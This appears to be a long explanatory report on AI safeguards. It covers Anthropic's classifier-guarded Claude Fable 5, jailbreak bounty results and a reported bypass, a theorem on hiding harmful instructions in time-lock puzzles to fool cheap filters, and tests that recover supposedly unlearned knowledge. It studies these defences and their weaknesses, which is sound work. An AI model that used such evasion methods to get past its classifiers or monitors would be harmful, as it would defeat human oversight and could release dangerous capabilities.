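The argument for filters is weaker for copyright. In the United States, a company can infringe copyright without intending to, and the penalties can include fixed damages for each work and the destruction of infringing material. A careful filter may reduce the number of violations and make a court more lenient, but it doesn't excuse the copies that get through.

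Companies nevertheless accept imperfect filters when they decide who bears legal risk. According to Microsoft's *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code*, GitHub takes legal responsibility for infringement claims over Copilot's suggestions under the Business and Enterprise plans, but only if the customer has blocked matching code. GitHub evidently considers the remaining risk small enough to take on, although researchers showed in 2022 that restyled copies could pass the filter.

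One fair test of reasonable effort is how easily an ordinary user can get the protected text. Ahmed and colleagues note that simple prompts were enough in the Munich case, whereas they themselves sometimes had to deliberately work around safeguards. A company whose filter fails only against persistent attackers has a better case than one whose chatbot outputs lyrics on request. In Germany, a defence of reasonable effort would cover only the model's answers. If the appeal court agrees that memorised lyrics make the weights a copy, OpenAI will need a licence or a model that doesn't contain the lyrics, however good its filter is.

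## The safety classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had classifiers to detect questions about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model. A small group of cybersecurity specialists got Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards. Anthropic says in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that Mythos 5 has the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Because Fable 5 is the same model, Anthropic relied on the classifiers to keep the public from using those capabilities.

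### Training a classifier from written rules

Fable's classifiers extend a method that Anthropic published in early 2025. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, designed it to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a field. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A person without expertise needs many correct answers to build such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only once is much less useful than a universal one.

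They build a classifier in four steps:

1. People write a "constitution", which lists content to block and similar content to allow. For chemical weapons, the first list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the second includes explaining high-school chemistry.
2. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for every item on both lists.
3. Software varies these examples by translating and rewording them and by imitating known jailbreaks.
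4. Anthropic fine-tunes a language model on the results, along with harmless examples from contractors that discourage it from flagging too much.

The original system had one classifier for the question and another for the answer. The output classifier estimates after every token how likely it is that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Its training minimises

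L = λ · L_next + Σ error(y, p_t)

Here y is 1 if the whole text is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_t is the estimate after t tokens. L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and the constant λ sets its weight.

Once the system has cut an answer off, it can't change its mind and continue. Training therefore moves gradually from judging each estimate separately to judging the highest one so far:

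p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1, …, s_t)

The raw estimate at token t is s_t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. If the raw estimates are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the third counts as 0.2 at the start and 0.7 at the end. This teaches the classifier to give a high estimate only when it is confident about the whole answer.

To change what the classifier blocks, Anthropic edits the lists, generates new examples and trains it again.

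### Forty-four percent of traffic

For the first big test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part, working more than 3,000 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none described an attack that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, too much for a usable product.

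Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of allowed content, only for chemical weapons. The success rate of synthetic jailbreak attempts fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Running the model cost 23.7% more.

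In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, and then four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Unlike real attackers, the participants had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and they faced classifiers that Anthropic didn't update during the week.

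Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts from the first test. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on one trained to refuse. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. Training the weights to refuse therefore added very little protection against these attackers, and nearly all of it came from the classifiers. The 16% is low because many attackers had changed the meaning of the question to get past the classifiers, so even a willing model didn't give the forbidden answer.

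### Reading the whole exchange and the model's internal numbers

The 2025 system checked questions and answers separately, although an answer can look harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the answer together with the question. This needed 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to reduce it.

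They first added a smaller classifier that screens everything and passes on only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic. It can afford many false alarms, because a flagged exchange only gets a closer look. They then replaced this screening classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while it reads and writes:

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

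The list ψ_t contains the activations from every layer at token t. Training sets the weights W and the constant b, and σ turns the result into a probability. Training averages the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm.

The probe adds little computation because it reuses activations the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe was nearly as good as a small separate classifier at recognising jailbreaks, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone.

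In the final system, the probe checks everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The score for those exchanges is

0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

For example, a probe score of 2.0 and a classifier score of −1.0 give a total of 0.65. The classifier's negative score lowers the total but doesn't cancel the probe's positive one.

The table compares the four systems. A serious bypass is one that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

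| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious bypasses | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

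The drop in cost is large and convincing, but the gain in security is less certain because the counts are so small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious bypasses on average, and chance would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The payment schemes and questions also differed between tests.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the older design refused 0.073% of traffic and the final system 0.05%. They emphasise a larger drop, from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Two of the newer systems refused less than the final one.

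No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours of testing. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers and no probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Whether Fable and Mythos share their weights

Beyond weapons, Fable 5's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers flagged requests instead, and the user is told. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* adds that Fable gives degraded answers about building cutting-edge AI.

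Anthropic calls Mythos 5 "the same underlying model as Fable 5" and states in a footnote that the safeguards are what distinguish the two. The natural reading is that they share one set of weights and have different classifiers, though Anthropic doesn't use the word "weights", and its description would also fit if one of them had a small trained add-on. Anthropic also reports that Fable performs "effectively the same" as Mythos in sessions without a flag.

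If so, Fable's safeguards removed nothing from the model. Everyone who uses Fable, even a hobbyist asking for a recipe, is using a model that could also find and exploit serious software flaws. Anyone who gets past all of its classifiers is in effect using Mythos.

Switching to Opus 4.8 has two advantages over refusing or garbling the question. A less capable model answers flagged requests, so the protection doesn't depend on a capable model withholding information. People whose harmless questions are flagged also still get a useful answer. Earlier researchers who wanted a system to behave like a model without the knowledge had to imitate one, whereas Anthropic already had a weaker model to use.

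Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch. This is much higher than the 0.05% rate for the weapons classifiers, even allowing for the many requests in a session. The rate is probably higher mainly because Anthropic was now blocking most of two sciences instead of a narrow set of weapons questions.

Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. An Anthropic partner sent Fable harmful single requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic conceded that preventing all such jailbreaks is probably impossible, and said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

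### Three days on the market

Users soon complained about the false alarms, according to Anthropic, which said on June 12 that many users found the safeguards too broad. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* on LessWrong defended the design on the grounds that nobody had to use Fable, since Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms as before.

At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

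The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), the bypass reportedly gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and the White House worried about China. But Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), called the episode a misunderstanding and the flaws the model had revealed minor and already known. It objected that a general rule of withdrawing models over one narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases by the leading developers.

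If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, bypassing Fable's classifiers is the same as gaining access to Mythos, and the dispute is only about how much of the model's ability the bypass unlocked. RANE's phrase "access to Mythos 5" makes it sound as if someone broke into a separate, restricted product.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the bypass gave access to no capability unique to Mythos. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government's assessment isn't public.

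### A new classifier

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos a few days earlier. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

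Anthropic fixed the problem with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company announced no change to the model itself, so the government apparently accepted a better detector as sufficient. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both are "extraordinarily strong".

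The figure of 99% covers one known technique and doesn't show how the classifier handles new ones. The repair also makes Fable flag more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic gives no number for this increase, so it is hard to judge whether the added protection outweighs the extra false alarms.

These false alarms are partly deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these requests a safety margin. A small jailbreak may then reach only harmless requests inside the margin, and Anthropic puts every reported bypass of Fable in this category. It made the margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model, so a bypass can count as minor because the classifier blocks so many requests unnecessarily.

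Since no industry standard existed for how serious a jailbreak is, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone can find or learn the technique

The June bypass would score low on the first of these criteria if other models can do the same. The government might weigh the criteria differently.

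### Fewer biology questions blocked

At launch, Fable passed almost every biology question to Opus 4.8, including ordinary questions about symptoms or laboratory results. On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier.

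The new classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, because work in these fields can be used for medicine or weapons. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, for instance, and they isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Anthropic concedes that Fable therefore isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

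We don't know how the update affected the miss rate. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "generally" still react to harmful and dual-use research, but it published only the drop in switches. A developer can reduce false alarms by drawing a more precise boundary, which doesn't weaken security, or by blocking less. Anthropic's description suggests it mostly drew a more precise boundary, but we would need both error rates to confirm this.

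By August the fallback model was Claude Opus 5, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes as better than Fable 5 at many tasks. A fallback protects people only if it is weak at the dangerous tasks, but each new generation will be stronger in general. Anthropic says that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 in biology, and it will have to check this again for each replacement.

Anthropic kept this arrangement in the next version. Its *System Card* (2026) of September 1 describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as "two configurations" of one model, which is even clearer than the wording in June. Fable 5.2, which was in use by November, keeps the name Anthropic gives the guarded version, so the split presumably continues. The name doesn't show which topics the classifiers block or how often they are wrong.

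### A theorem about cheap filters

Anthropic describes Fable's classifiers as smaller systems than the model they guard, which keeps them affordable. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on such filters in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no input filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

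The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The best-known one asks for

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n, and n is the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and square it t times. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can replace the huge exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

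Let p = 3 and q = 11, so n is 33. If r is 2 and t is 5, the slow way is to square five times modulo 33, which gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The short cut uses (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20. Dividing 2^5 = 32 by 20 leaves a remainder of 12, and dividing 2^12 = 4,096 by 33 leaves 4, the same answer. The short cut saves no work here, but if t were a billion, the solver would need a billion squarings, while the maker's exponent would still be below 20.

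In the proof, the solution to such a puzzle is the key to an encrypted harmful instruction. The puzzle and the encrypted text look like random digits, so a program that writes ordinary prompts can use them in place of its usual random choices. The resulting prompt might be an ordinary question about gardening. The model in the proof recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter that runs faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle and can't detect that there is one.

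The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, and so do one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography relies on such assumptions, but nobody has proved them.
- The filter has much less computing time than the model. Its developer may have tested the model with many prompts, but the filter can't see the model's weights.
- The filter has to let nearly all harmless prompts through. Without this condition, a filter could succeed by blocking everything.

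### What the theorem leaves open

The model in the proof is artificial, with a built-in routine for solving hidden puzzles. In the preprint *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before somebody exploited them, citing a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum in which thieves stole more than $60 million. They also argue that a filter imposed from outside has to work for every model, so a single counterexample is enough. This is a good argument against a regulator who wants to filter models without inspecting them, but a weaker one against Anthropic, which trains its own model and can adapt the filter to it.

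The theorem also doesn't predict how often real attacks succeed, so Ball and colleagues tested two small public filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through and ShieldGemma 79%. When they disguised the prompts using methods inspired by the proof, Llama Guard 2 let 66–88% through and ShieldGemma 78–92%, depending on the method. The weakness therefore isn't purely theoretical, but both filters are much simpler than Anthropic's.

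Fable's classifiers also check the model's output. In the proof, the model follows the hidden instruction and writes an ordinary harmful answer, which an output classifier could recognise. Ball and colleagues have a second theorem for output filters that holds even for filters with more computing power than the model. But it concerns answers whose harm can be detected only by a longer computation than the filter can do. Their example of hard-to-spot harm is a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. Readable instructions for a weapon are much easier to recognise, so the second theorem seems less of a threat to classifiers like Fable's.

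Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering takes about as much computing power as the model itself, along with access to its weights and internal structure. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) summarize this as "intelligence cannot be separated from judgment". The proof shows only that filters fail for some models when they use less computing power than the model and lack this access, so it does not establish a general practical rule.

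The theorem doesn't apply to probes like the one Cunningham and colleagues built. Such a probe does little computing of its own, but it reads the model's activations and so uses the results of all the computing the model has done. If the model unlocks a hidden instruction, the unlocked text has to be represented somewhere in those activations. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a probe to fail. A probe could still miss the instruction, because it only adds up weighted numbers, and the model may represent the instruction in a form that such a sum doesn't pick up. Testers found one serious bypass of the system that included the probe.

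That system guarded an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes Fable's classifiers as "separate AI systems" that extend its previous work, and its announcements about them don't mention activations. If the classifiers read only text, they have the disadvantage the theorem describes, and their main defence against it is that they also read Fable's answers.

### What a miss costs

The strongest argument for Anthropic's design is that the same knowledge is both dangerous and valuable. Mythos 5 outperformed specialised models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Editing the weights or filtering the training data would deny the skill to everyone. With classifiers, Anthropic can give cybersecurity partners the model without the cyber safeguards, and it plans to give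 selected biologists a version without the biology safeguards. Its Life Sciences Verification Program also offers professionals more permissive biology safeguards.

Classifiers can also be repaired quickly. Anthropic deployed a new classifier within three weeks of the shutdown and redrew the biology boundary within weeks. It argues that the alternative to a crude early classifier was to delay the whole release by weeks or months.

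When the classifiers miss a harmful request, the full model answers it. The damage depends on the task. Sharma and colleagues imagined a project with many independent steps, where an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. With ten steps, the chance of getting all the details is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They stress that this is only an illustration, but it explains why Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which would bring the chance at every step close to 100%. The reasoning is less reassuring for hacking, where an attacker may need only one working exploit.

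A bypass can make the model perform worse, because the disguise can interfere with the task. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with harmless questions from a difficult science test. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. They find this only slightly reassuring, because the size of the loss varies and attackers can look for methods that reduce performance less.

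The design also needs constant monitoring. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, so it has to detect and stop attacks while they are under way. It stores all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for business customers, and is setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. If the knowledge were gone from the model, this monitoring would be unnecessary. Anyone who stole the weights would also have Mythos without the classifiers.

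The trade-off seems defensible for a model that people can use only through Anthropic or its partners, as long as Anthropic finds serious bypasses before attackers do. Most of the public evidence that it can do so comes from Anthropic itself. In June, however, Amazon's researchers found the bypass, and the repair became urgent only because of the government's order.

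## Whether changing the weights removes more

The main objection to guardrails is that they leave the knowledge in the model. The same objection applies to editing the weights unless editing removes the knowledge, and most editing methods got their good scores on tests that checked only the model's answers. Researchers have since tried to recover the supposedly forgotten facts from edited models.

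### What the edits do

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, which makes that text less probable. If p(x) is the probability the model gives to a forgotten text x, the method minimises

L = log p(x)

This loss has no lower limit, so training never converges. After the model has stopped giving the answer, further steps keep changing weights it needs for other things. A common variant, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.

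NPO gives the loss a floor. Let r be the text's current probability divided by its probability before editing. The loss is then

L = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

With the constant β set to 1, the loss is 1.39 at the start, 0.19 once the text is ten times less probable, and 0.02 once it is a hundred times less probable. By then the loss can barely fall any further, and the weights nearly stop changing.

RMU works on the model's internal numbers instead of its answers. It minimises

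L = Σ ‖h(t) − c · u‖²

Here h(t) is the list of numbers that a chosen layer produces at token t of a hazardous text, u is a fixed random list, and c scales it. After enough training, the layer produces much the same noise for any hazardous text. A second term keeps the numbers for harmless text close to their original values.

None of these losses measures whether a fact is still in the weights. Gradient ascent and NPO reach a low loss once the model gives the answer a low probability, and RMU does so once hazardous text no longer produces its usual activations.

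### Retraining on some facts and asking about others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger began with a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if the edited weights would look the same whichever year were true. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

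where Y is the right answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I, the mutual information, measures how much one reveals about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they approximated it with an experiment:

1. They collected facts that a model knew and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century.
2. They divided the facts into five groups of 157 and made the model unlearn all of them.
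3. They retrained the edited model on four of the groups, 628 facts in all.
4. They tested it on the fifth group.

Retraining on the other four groups of facts couldn't bring back the fifth if the edit had removed it. But if the edit had only trained the model to withhold facts of this kind, retraining might undo that for all five groups.

Deeb and Roger applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama-3-8B. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but tested them as four-choice questions, and kept each edit weak enough that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. Their measure was

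recovery rate = edited model's accuracy after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy after the same retraining

For facts the model learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Stronger edits helped little. Even when RMU reduced accuracy on the retain questions to 25%, no better than guessing, retraining recovered much of the model's knowledge of the forgotten years. Retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy in an edited model that RMU's inventors supplied.

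The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge the attack recovers, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the answers right. If the original model scores 70%, a model that had lost all the tested knowledge would still have a recovery rate of about 36%, though that is far below 88%.

The results were different for invented names and birth years, which Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on before unlearning. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen these facts reached 31.2% accuracy at best after the same retraining, so these two methods had apparently removed nearly all of what the test could detect. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is easier to reverse. TOFU also adds its invented authors by fine-tuning, so a good result there may not carry over to a real person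 the model read about in its original training.

The test can prove that knowledge is present but not that it is absent, since an edit could hide each fact in a different part of the network. Deeb and Roger tried to make their own test fail, using a model edited to withhold some people's birthdays while still giving others. The editing lowered accuracy on the withheld birthdays to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

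### Edits that are harder to reverse

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, from May 2026, offers an explanation for these recoveries. As Llama-3.1-8B reads the forget set, its internal numbers vary mostly along a few directions that nearly all the texts share, called dominant components. Many minor components carry the details of particular texts. Unlearning mostly changes the dominant ones, and retraining on similar text restores exactly those. A simplified model of the process gives

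recovered share ≈ 1 − e^(−c · σ² · n)

where σ² is how much the texts vary along a component, n is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose c · n is 0.3. A component with a variance of 10 then recovers 95% of its original state, while one with a variance of 0.1 recovers 3%.

The paper's method, MCU, therefore excludes the dominant components from the unlearning loss. It works best with CIR, an earlier method that leaves dominant components out of each weight update. The table gives accuracy on 20% of the forgotten facts, before and after retraining on the other 80%. The MLP Breaking edit pushes the outputs of the MLP layers away from their original values.

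| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

The full combination is real progress. It keeps accuracy after retraining within about seven points of guessing and lowers the general-subjects score of 65.1 by no more than 1.3 points. RMU lowered that score by between 8 and 20 points, and retraining still recovered most of the knowledge. Much of the improvement comes from CIR, since adding MCU to MLP Breaking without CIR only lowered the cybersecurity score after retraining from 55.8 to 52.0.

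The paper focuses on retraining and leaves attacks through questions to future work. Discouragingly, when Deeb and Roger tested an earlier method designed to resist fine-tuning, they recovered the facts after trying a wider range of training settings.

### Describing a person without the name

A name filter misses questions that don't contain the name, and an edit to the weights can have the same weakness. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that describe a person through one fact and ask for another. A question might describe someone through the Hyperloop transport concept, with the company Neuralink as the correct choice. To answer it, the model has to connect both facts to Elon Musk.

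Models are normally less accurate when a question describes its subject instead of naming it. On obscure actors, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 77.6% to 56.9% when the name was missing. An edit that removed the knowledge should therefore lower accuracy on questions that use descriptions at least as much as on questions that use names.

Maharjan and Liu edited Qwen3-8B to forget Musk, using 300 questions and answers about him, and tested it on descriptions that the original model had solved:

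| Method | Word overlap with correct answers, name given | Correct, description only | Correct, descriptions of related people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.27 | 58% | 77% |
| Gradient difference | 0.28 | 69% | 74% |
| NPO | 0.11 | 65% | 76% |

In about nine cases out of ten, the edited models wrote Musk's name in their reasoning before choosing an answer. When Maharjan and Liu told a model not to mention the name, its accuracy on 50 questions it had previously answered correctly fell to 63%, so the name usually helped it reach the answer.

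The study describes these edits as successful on named questions, but only NPO reduced the word overlap much. The evidence for the other two is that the correct answers became much less probable. The results in the last column also count against the edits. After gradient ascent, the model could no longer answer 42% of the questions about Musk and 23% of those about people it was supposed to remember, so this edit was not very selective.

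NPO gave mixed results for other people. Answers to questions about a well-known sportsperson were still 79% correct, but those about a well-known entertainer were only 37% correct. For obscure people the figures ranged from 60% to 90%, although the models never wrote their names. The benchmark has only about 8 to 11 questions per obscure person on average, so a few answers could have changed these figures considerably. Llama-3-8B did forget Musk, scoring between 35% and 40%, but it forgot the related people almost as thoroughly.

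### Asking a second time

In most benchmarks, the model answers each question once, but people using a chatbot often question its answer. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) tests what happens when they do. Pan and Wang, who also developed ICCU, made Llama-3-8B unlearn WMDP's hazardous biology questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the last column, they removed the model's first answer from the options whenever it was wrong, so guessing among the remaining three gives 33%.

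| Method | First answer | After a request to reconsider | Second try after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | 65.5 | 48.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 41.5 | 67.5 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 36.8 |

When asked to reconsider, the NPO model changed 26% of its answers, and its accuracy rose by almost 23 points. Nearly all the changes were therefore from wrong to right, which a model without the knowledge couldn't have done. If we assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the figures in the last column imply that the NPO model still knew about 40% of the answers it had first got wrong, and the RMU model about 5%. The original model's 48.9% isn't a fair comparison, because that model had already answered the easier questions correctly.

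An earlier conversation on another subject had much less effect. It raised the NPO model's accuracy from 25.3% to at most 31.8%, and the original model also improved by a few points.

Before the test began, the NPO and gradient ascent models scored 27.7% and 24.8% on general subjects, compared with 57.4% for the original model. The edits had evidently disrupted the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions of any kind, and a second request partly restored it.

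RMU looks much better here, but Pan and Wang doubt that it removed more knowledge. When told that its answer was wrong, the RMU model changed it only 18% of the time, so it may have become unresponsive. Once a conversation touched on the hazardous material, the model's score on general subjects fell from 55.2% to 23.0%. A single question about virology could therefore make its answers worse for the rest of a harmless conversation.

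*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) also found that RMU resists attacks but damages neighbouring knowledge. The most successful of several attacks raised accuracy on hazardous biology only from 25% to 28% for a Llama-3-8B edited with RMU, compared with 26% to 60% for one edited with SimNPO. But editing with RMU had already lowered the model's score on 100 harmless questions from neighbouring parts of biology from 100% to 26%. GPT-5.2 wrote these questions and no biologist checked them. The perfect score from such a small model suggests that they were easy, which makes the drop more worrying because the model had lost even simple, safe biology.

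On TOFU, by contrast, RMU leaked the most of four edited models, at 84.3%, while the lowest rate was 72.8%. The forget set may explain part of the difference. RMU scrambles everything that resembles the forget set, which works better for removing a whole field like virology than for removing two authors among 200 similar ones.

### A guardrail that leaked less than several edits

In November 2026, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, introduced EASE, which leaves the weights alone and corrects the scores for each possible next token. It uses two small helper models. One learns the forgotten material together with similar material that the model should keep, and the other learns only the similar material. The corrected score is

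main model's score − β₁ · first helper's score + β₂ · second helper's score

Suppose the main model scores "Whitby" at 9 and "Leeds" at 6 as Orrell's birthplace, and both constants are 1. The first helper has learned about Orrell and gives "Whitby" 5 and "Leeds" 1. The second has learned only about other novelists and gives both towns 1. "Whitby" ends at 5 and "Leeds" at 6, so the model writes "Leeds". For a novelist in the retain set, the two helpers roughly cancel out, and the model keeps its original answer.

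Cong and colleagues asked each system 40 questions about forgotten TOFU authors in two kinds of adversarial conversation. The table shows how much the answers overlapped with the correct ones, and lower overlap means less leakage.

| System | First kind | Second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Retrained | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| SimNPO | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Gradient difference | 0.44 | 0.43 |
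| NPO | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| EASE | 0.24 | 0.25 |

A system that still contains the information it is supposed to forget can leak less of it than one with edited weights. SimNPO leaked about as much as the untouched model, although it often has one of the best Forget Quality scores. EASE's advantage over NPO is too small to mean much with only 40 questions, and the comparison didn't include RMU. EASE also revealed less than the retrained model, so, like CURE, it suppresses more than it would if it faithfully imitated forgetting.

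EASE showed a more practical advantage on questions that asked about a forgotten author and a remembered one together. A filter that refuses the whole question would withhold both answers. Across 232 such questions, EASE's responses overlapped less than NPO's with the forgotten answers (0.245 versus 0.310) and more with the answers it should give (0.259 versus 0.165).

The helpers increase the compute needed for each answer to about 1.56 times the original amount on Llama-2-7B. Cong and colleagues say that EASE, like other guardrails, doesn't remove information from the weights.

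### Leaving the material out of training

A developer can avoid the problem by never training the model on the unwanted text. This requires a detector too, but it checks documents before training instead of questions afterwards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built one in two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data.
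2. A small classifier read the rest and rejected those that it judged to contain hazardous knowledge.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every document the list flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training data. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

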